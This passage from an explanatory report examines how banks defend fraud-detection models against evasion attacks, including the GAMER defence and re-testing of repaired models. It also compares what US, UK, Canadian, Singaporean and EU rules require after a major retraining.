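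GAMER combines two models. The first uses every feature, and the second is trained on records with features hidden at random according to these probabilities. If the first model flags a payment, GAMER treats it as fraud. Otherwise, GAMER compares the two models' scores. An unusually large difference suggests that someone has falsified the payment, so GAMER uses the second model's decision.

#### What the real attacks showed

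Tan and colleagues tested GAMER on two months of the company's transactions, including the attacks of January 2023. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In a daily comparison using LightGBM, GAMER's F1 was on average 67.5% higher than that of its own model without the defence. A separate comparison on the same data shows a smaller gain, from 0.534 to 0.666 (about 25%). Averaging daily percentages may explain part of the difference, because a day when the undefended model did very badly can produce a huge percentage gain. The 67.5% is a relative improvement in F1 and does not mean that 67.5% more frauds were caught.

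GAMER raised the F1 of a neural network for tabular data by 24%, while four versions of adversarial training changed it by between −6% and +6%. These versions used attacks developed for images, so the experiment doesn't show whether GAMER would beat Melo and colleagues' fraud-specific training.

On unattacked IEEE-CIS data, GAMER lowered F1 by 3.45% relative to the undefended model, while adversarial training lowered it by 27% to 37%. But GAMER needs estimates of what each feature costs to falsify. In simulations, errors of up to 300% in those estimates lowered F1 by an average of only 6.5%.

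The company also reported that GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by roughly 20% and that daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. Some attackers moved to other payment platforms, so part of the company's gain came at other firms' expense. Without a comparison group, it's hard to tell how much of the drop in attempts GAMER caused.

If the model randomly selects a new set of features for every payment, a fraudster could resubmit a rejected payment until the selection leaves out the falsified feature. The bank would need to limit retries or keep the same selection for similar payments from one account.

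### Protection outside the model

A bank can respond to a single trick without changing the model. If fraudsters get through by making small purchases from unfamiliar phones, the bank can ask cardholders to use their banking app to confirm the first payment from any new device. The €122 purchase then needs the cardholder's approval, whatever its fraud score.

Extra authentication has weaknesses. Paladini and colleagues describe fraudsters who steal one-time codes, and others who take over a transfer on the victim's own device and redirect the money. A new-device check wouldn't stop the second group. The checks also inconvenience honest customers. If 2,000 of them receive a request each week and 3% abandon their purchase, shops lose 60 sales a week.

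The bank can add a temporary rule quickly, but fraudsters can easily learn to avoid it. If the bank reviews every first payment over €100 from a new device, a fraudster can spend €99. Rules work best when they target something hard for fraudsters to change, such as the accounts that receive the stolen money, and when they expire unless staff renew them.

The bank can also run the old and new models together and stop a payment if either flags it. In the earlier comparison, at least one of the two models withstood attacks on 1,400 of the 2,000 frauds. An attacker would have to get the same altered payment past both models, so together they would catch at least those 1,400 (70%), compared with 65% for the new model alone.

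This protection increases false alarms. If each model flags 0.35% of legitimate payments, the two together flag between 0.35% and 0.70%, depending on how much their alerts overlap. Raising both thresholds to bring the combined rate back to 0.35% would give up some of the extra protection. The bank also has to maintain two sets of features and possibly pay two data suppliers.

Keeping only the old model avoids the new weakness but leaves the bank exposed to the frauds that prompted the retraining. A compromise is to use the new model only for customers or products where it passed the test. The bank then has to check that fraudsters can't choose which model scores them, for example by opening a different type of account.

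### Attacking the repaired model again

The repaired model needs a new search for attacks, like any retrained model, but this time the tester has to know how the repair works. Otherwise, the test shows only whether the model resists attackers who don't know how the repair works.

The artificial-fraud defence was much less effective against better-informed attackers. Attackers with no or partial knowledge stole at most €3,270 on average from the bank using the repaired XGBoost model, and in four of the six settings they stole nothing. Attackers who knew the model and its defence stole between €76,353 and €146,059, depending on their strategy. That was still 69% to 81% less than without the defence, but tests with only the less-informed attackers would have greatly overstated the benefit.

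Even this may not be the worst case, because the informed attacker could check every transfer against the repaired model but still chose amounts and times as before. Paladini and colleagues leave attacks designed around the defence to future work.

Each repair suggests a different attack to try:

- **Clipping:** keep every value within three standard deviations, where clipping has no effect.
- **Artificial frauds with unfamiliar connections:** send the transfer from the victim's own device.
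- **GAMER:** look for a payment to which both models give a similarly low score, so that the difference doesn't reveal the falsification.
- **A rule for payments over €100:** split the purchase into smaller payments.

The tester also needs a different search method from the one used in the repair. Adversarial training can make a gradient attack fail without removing the weakness, and an evolutionary search may still find it.

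The new test must use frauds that were not used in the repair. If the team trained the model on the 100 newly exposed frauds, it may catch them again only because it has memorised them. The tester should also match the false-positive rates again, so that nobody mistakes a stricter threshold for a repair.

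## What do regulators and standards require after a major retraining?

Regulators generally expect a bank to check a rebuilt fraud-detection model before relying on it, but they rarely require the bank to test it against attacks. US and Canadian guidance on bank models doesn't mention adversarial testing. The EU's AI Act requires protection against adversarial examples, but only for a class of systems that excludes fraud detection.

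Most of the relevant rules concern model risk, the possibility of losses from decisions based on a model's output. Others cover AI systems or the security of a bank's technology as a whole.

### Which rules cover a fraud-detection model?

In April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their model-risk guidance since 2011. The new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from data. A boosted-tree fraud score fits that definition. The guidance excludes generative AI and fixed rules without a statistical basis, such as reviewing every first payment over €100 from a new device. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

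In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so payment firms without that permission are outside its scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) explains that the authority narrowed the scope after a consultation. Since May 2024, the firms covered have had to apply *SS1/23* to all models that inform business decisions, including fraud models and models bought from vendors.

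Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has issued two versions of the same guideline. Until 1 May 2027, *Enterprise-Wide Model Risk Management for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2017) applies to any model that could materially affect a bank's risk. Its examples include credit scoring but not fraud detection. Banks with approved capital models should follow all of it, while other banks must at least list their models and identify the riskiest. From 1 May 2027, *Guideline E-23* (2025) will cover all federally regulated financial institutions, and its definition of a model includes machine learning.

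The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The guidelines on oversight take effect in October 2027 and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. A basic policy is enough for uses that could do little harm, such as proofreading emails, but a model that blocks payments is unlikely to qualify as such a use.

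The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Article 15, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, therefore doesn't bind an ordinary fraud-detection model. A bank may not be able to rely on the exception if it uses the same score to detect fraudulent loan applications and to judge whether applicants can repay.

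The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the information and communication technology of banks, payment institutions and other financial firms, including the software that runs their fraud models.

The table compares these texts with three voluntary ones: the UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security, the related European standard ETSI EN 304 223, and AI 100-2, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

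| Text | Covers fraud models? | Fresh validation after a major retraining? | Names adversarial testing? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2026 | Yes, mainly at large banks | Depends on the change | No | No |
| UK SS1/23 | Yes, at firms with approved capital models | Independent validation is a general principle | Not among its five principles | Supervisory expectation |
| Canada's E-23, until May 2027 | Yes, if material | Yes, if the bank considers the change material | No | Supervisory expectation |
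| Canada's E-23, from May 2027 | Yes | A review, scaled to the risk | No | Supervisory expectation |
| Singapore's guidelines, from 2027 | Yes | Testing and change management | MAS mentioned it in a 2024 paper | Supervisory expectation |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Not for fraud models | Requires protection against such attacks | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| DORA | Yes, as software | The bank must test changes | No | Yes |
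| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, if within their definition of AI | New security tests after a major update | Covers security testing and adversarial attacks | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Describes attacks that apply to them | No | Defines the attacks | No |

### When does retraining call for a new validation?

The guideline now in force from OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, is the clearest of the bank rules on what a major retraining requires. It lists a new data source as an example of a change that may be material. If a bank considers a change material, it should examine the changed model as rigorously as a new one. Minor changes also need approval, but a summary process is enough. Each bank has to define "material" itself, so two banks could treat the same retraining differently.

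The version that takes effect in May 2027 lists more triggers for a review. Changes to a model or significant changes to its data, including new sources, altered definitions and shifts in quality, should prompt one. The bank bases the extent of the review on the model's risk rating, which it should update when the data change materially. A major retraining will therefore call for a review, but not always a complete validation.

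The US guidance gives banks more discretion. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, and when and how often they validate it afterwards depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The agencies don't define when a rebuilt model counts as a new one.

They do allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete if there is an urgent business need. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An emergency release to a small share of customers during a wave of fraud could meet those conditions. Canada's current guideline also allows a bank to use a model before review in exceptional cases, but the bank has to document each exception.

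Under DORA, a financial firm must record, test, assess and approve changes to its technology, and put them into service in a controlled way. Replacing the model that decides which payments to stop almost certainly counts as a change. Most firms must also assess the risks of each major change to their network and information systems, and test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. But DORA doesn't specify how to test a retrained model, so a bank could check that the new version runs reliably and returns scores on time without testing it against transactions designed to evade detection.

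The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 come closest to covering major retraining. Under both, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing. Neither sets a numerical threshold for "major". The ETSI standard focuses on systems that contain deep neural networks, so a bank that uses boosted trees might have to apply it by analogy.

### Where do attacks appear in the rules?

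In their guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies list several kinds of model testing, including tests on data from outside the training sample or from a later period, comparisons of different assumptions, and checks of data quality. Validators may also compare the model with other models and examine unusual results. Attacking the model could help them find its limitations, which is one purpose of validation, but the guidance does not direct them to do it.

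OSFI's guidance includes sensitivity testing, which examines how a model behaves under a range of assumptions. This resembles adversarial testing but can miss weaknesses that an adversarial test would find. For example, a reviewer might lower the amount of every fraudulent payment by 10% and find that the average score barely changes. The €180 headphones would then cost €162, still 6.5 times the cardholder's average payment, and the model would stop the purchase. An attacker searching for a price that gets past the model would find that €122 works.

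From May 2027, Canadian institutions should also assess cybersecurity risk before putting a model into service. A bank could include evasion and poisoning in that assessment, or look only at who has access to the model and whether the servers are secure.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has come closer to recommending simulated attacks. Its 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, presents observations from a review of financial institutions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*, the paper describes testing that includes sensitivity analysis, assessments of sub-populations, stress testing and adversarial simulations. Because these are observed practices, the paper is better evidence that some institutions run such simulations than that all of them must.

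Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and adversarial examples in high-risk systems. The Act also requires a new compliance assessment if a bank substantially modifies such a system. Once these duties apply, a lender's credit-scoring model may need documented protection against manipulated applications, while the fraud model that checks the same applications does not.

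NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, gives banks and testers a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks on predictive models as evasion, poisoning or privacy attacks, and describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A validator can use it to check whether a threat model omits a type of attack, but it doesn't set a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Both this report and the 2026 Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which is linked to the US Treasury, are voluntary.

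### What happens if a bank doesn't follow the guidance?

The US agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following their guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore couldn't object to a missing adversarial test simply because the guidance recommends sound validation. The objection would be stronger if the bank had suffered repeated evasion attacks and released another model without examining the weakness they exploited.

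The UK, Canadian and Singaporean texts set out what supervisors expect. They aren't statutes, but a supervisor can consider a bank's failure to meet them when judging how well it manages risk. DORA and the AI Act are law within their scope. A bank can also make a voluntary standard legally binding by contract, for example by requiring a fraud-model vendor to follow ETSI EN 304 223 after each major update.

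### A bank retrains on a merged bank's transactions

Suppose a bank with $25 billion in assets buys one with $8 billion. It rebuilds its fraud model on both banks' payments, and 30% of the new training records come from the acquired bank. That bank used a different supplier of device data and didn't count payments as fraud when customers had been tricked into making them. The retrained model catches more fraud than the old one in an ordinary test.

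If the buyer is American, the merger raises its assets to about $33 billion, above the level at which the agencies expect their guidance to be most relevant. The bank should monitor whether changes in its customers and activities affect the model, and assess the supplier's product even if the supplier keeps its methods secret. The bank still has to decide how much new validation the retraining needs.

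If the buyer is Canadian, using the acquired bank's records may count as a material modification under the current guideline. After May 2027, the retraining will meet three of OSFI's triggers for a review because the model has changed, the data have a new source, and the two banks define fraud differently. The data should have a documented origin and represent the customers the model will score. The reviewer should be independent of the developers and could recommend approval despite a known weakness if other safeguards compensate for it.

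DORA requires a buyer in the EU to test and approve the change. For a buyer in the UK, the requirements depend first on whether it has permission to use its own capital models.

The next table sorts the bank's main decisions by how much freedom these texts leave it.

| Decision | Status |
|---|---|
| Test and approve the change before it affects payments | Required in the EU by DORA |
| Have independent staff review the rebuilt model | Expected in Canada if the change is material, and advised in the US |
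| Trace the acquired bank's data and compare its fraud labels | Expected in Canada from May 2027; the US guidance advises checks of data quality |
| Repeat security tests because the update is major | Advised by the UK code and ETSI |
| Keep the old model available | Canada's guidelines treat a retired model as a possible fallback |
| Search for attacks on both models and compare the results | Left to the bank |
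| Limit newly exposed frauds to 5%, 8% or another share | Left to the bank |

A bank could therefore follow the model-risk guidance closely and still not know whether the acquired data had made its model easier to evade. An ordinary comparison might also miss the labeling problem if the test records use the acquired bank's definition of fraud.

### Why do supervisors prefer principles to fixed tests?

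The US agencies argue that a practice that works at one bank may not work at another with different risks, and that similar models can pose different risks at different banks. For example, a model that can block large transfers needs closer examination than one that only ranks small purchases for review. OSFI's *Backgrounder* adds that a framework covering every technology without prohibiting particular methods leaves institutions room to innovate. MAS reported "strong support" for a principles-based approach among respondents to its consultation, although many of them would presumably have had to carry out any fixed test MAS required.

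Supervisors also have reason to be cautious about prescribing a specific test. *FraudBench* shows that a test that handles domain constraints poorly can make a vulnerable model look almost impossible to attack. Banks could also train their models to resist a fixed test while fraudsters used other attacks.

One objection to principles-based guidance is that it allows a bank to skip adversarial tests. The bank could test the retrained model on later payments, compare it with the old one, check the data, document the results and monitor performance after release. These steps would cover the main activities in the US guidance without testing the model on altered fraudulent payments. It could then approve a model that catches more fraud than the old one on ordinary payments but less under attack. Monitoring would reveal the weakness only after fraudsters had exploited it and customers had reported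 the losses.

The US agencies expect "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts with enough authority to change the outcome examine the model critically. These experts could insist on an adversarial test, but one who specialises in credit risk may not think of it, and a team under pressure to release the model has little reason to suggest it.

Supervisors could let each bank choose its attacks but require it to show its threat model, the results for the old and new models, and its reasons for omitting any test. This would make omissions visible without prescribing a method that could soon become outdated. It would also add work for small banks, so supervisors might limit the requirement to major retrainings of models that can block payments. The US agencies may have a chance to consider such a requirement, since KPMG (2026) reported in April that they planned to request information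 on banks' use of AI models.
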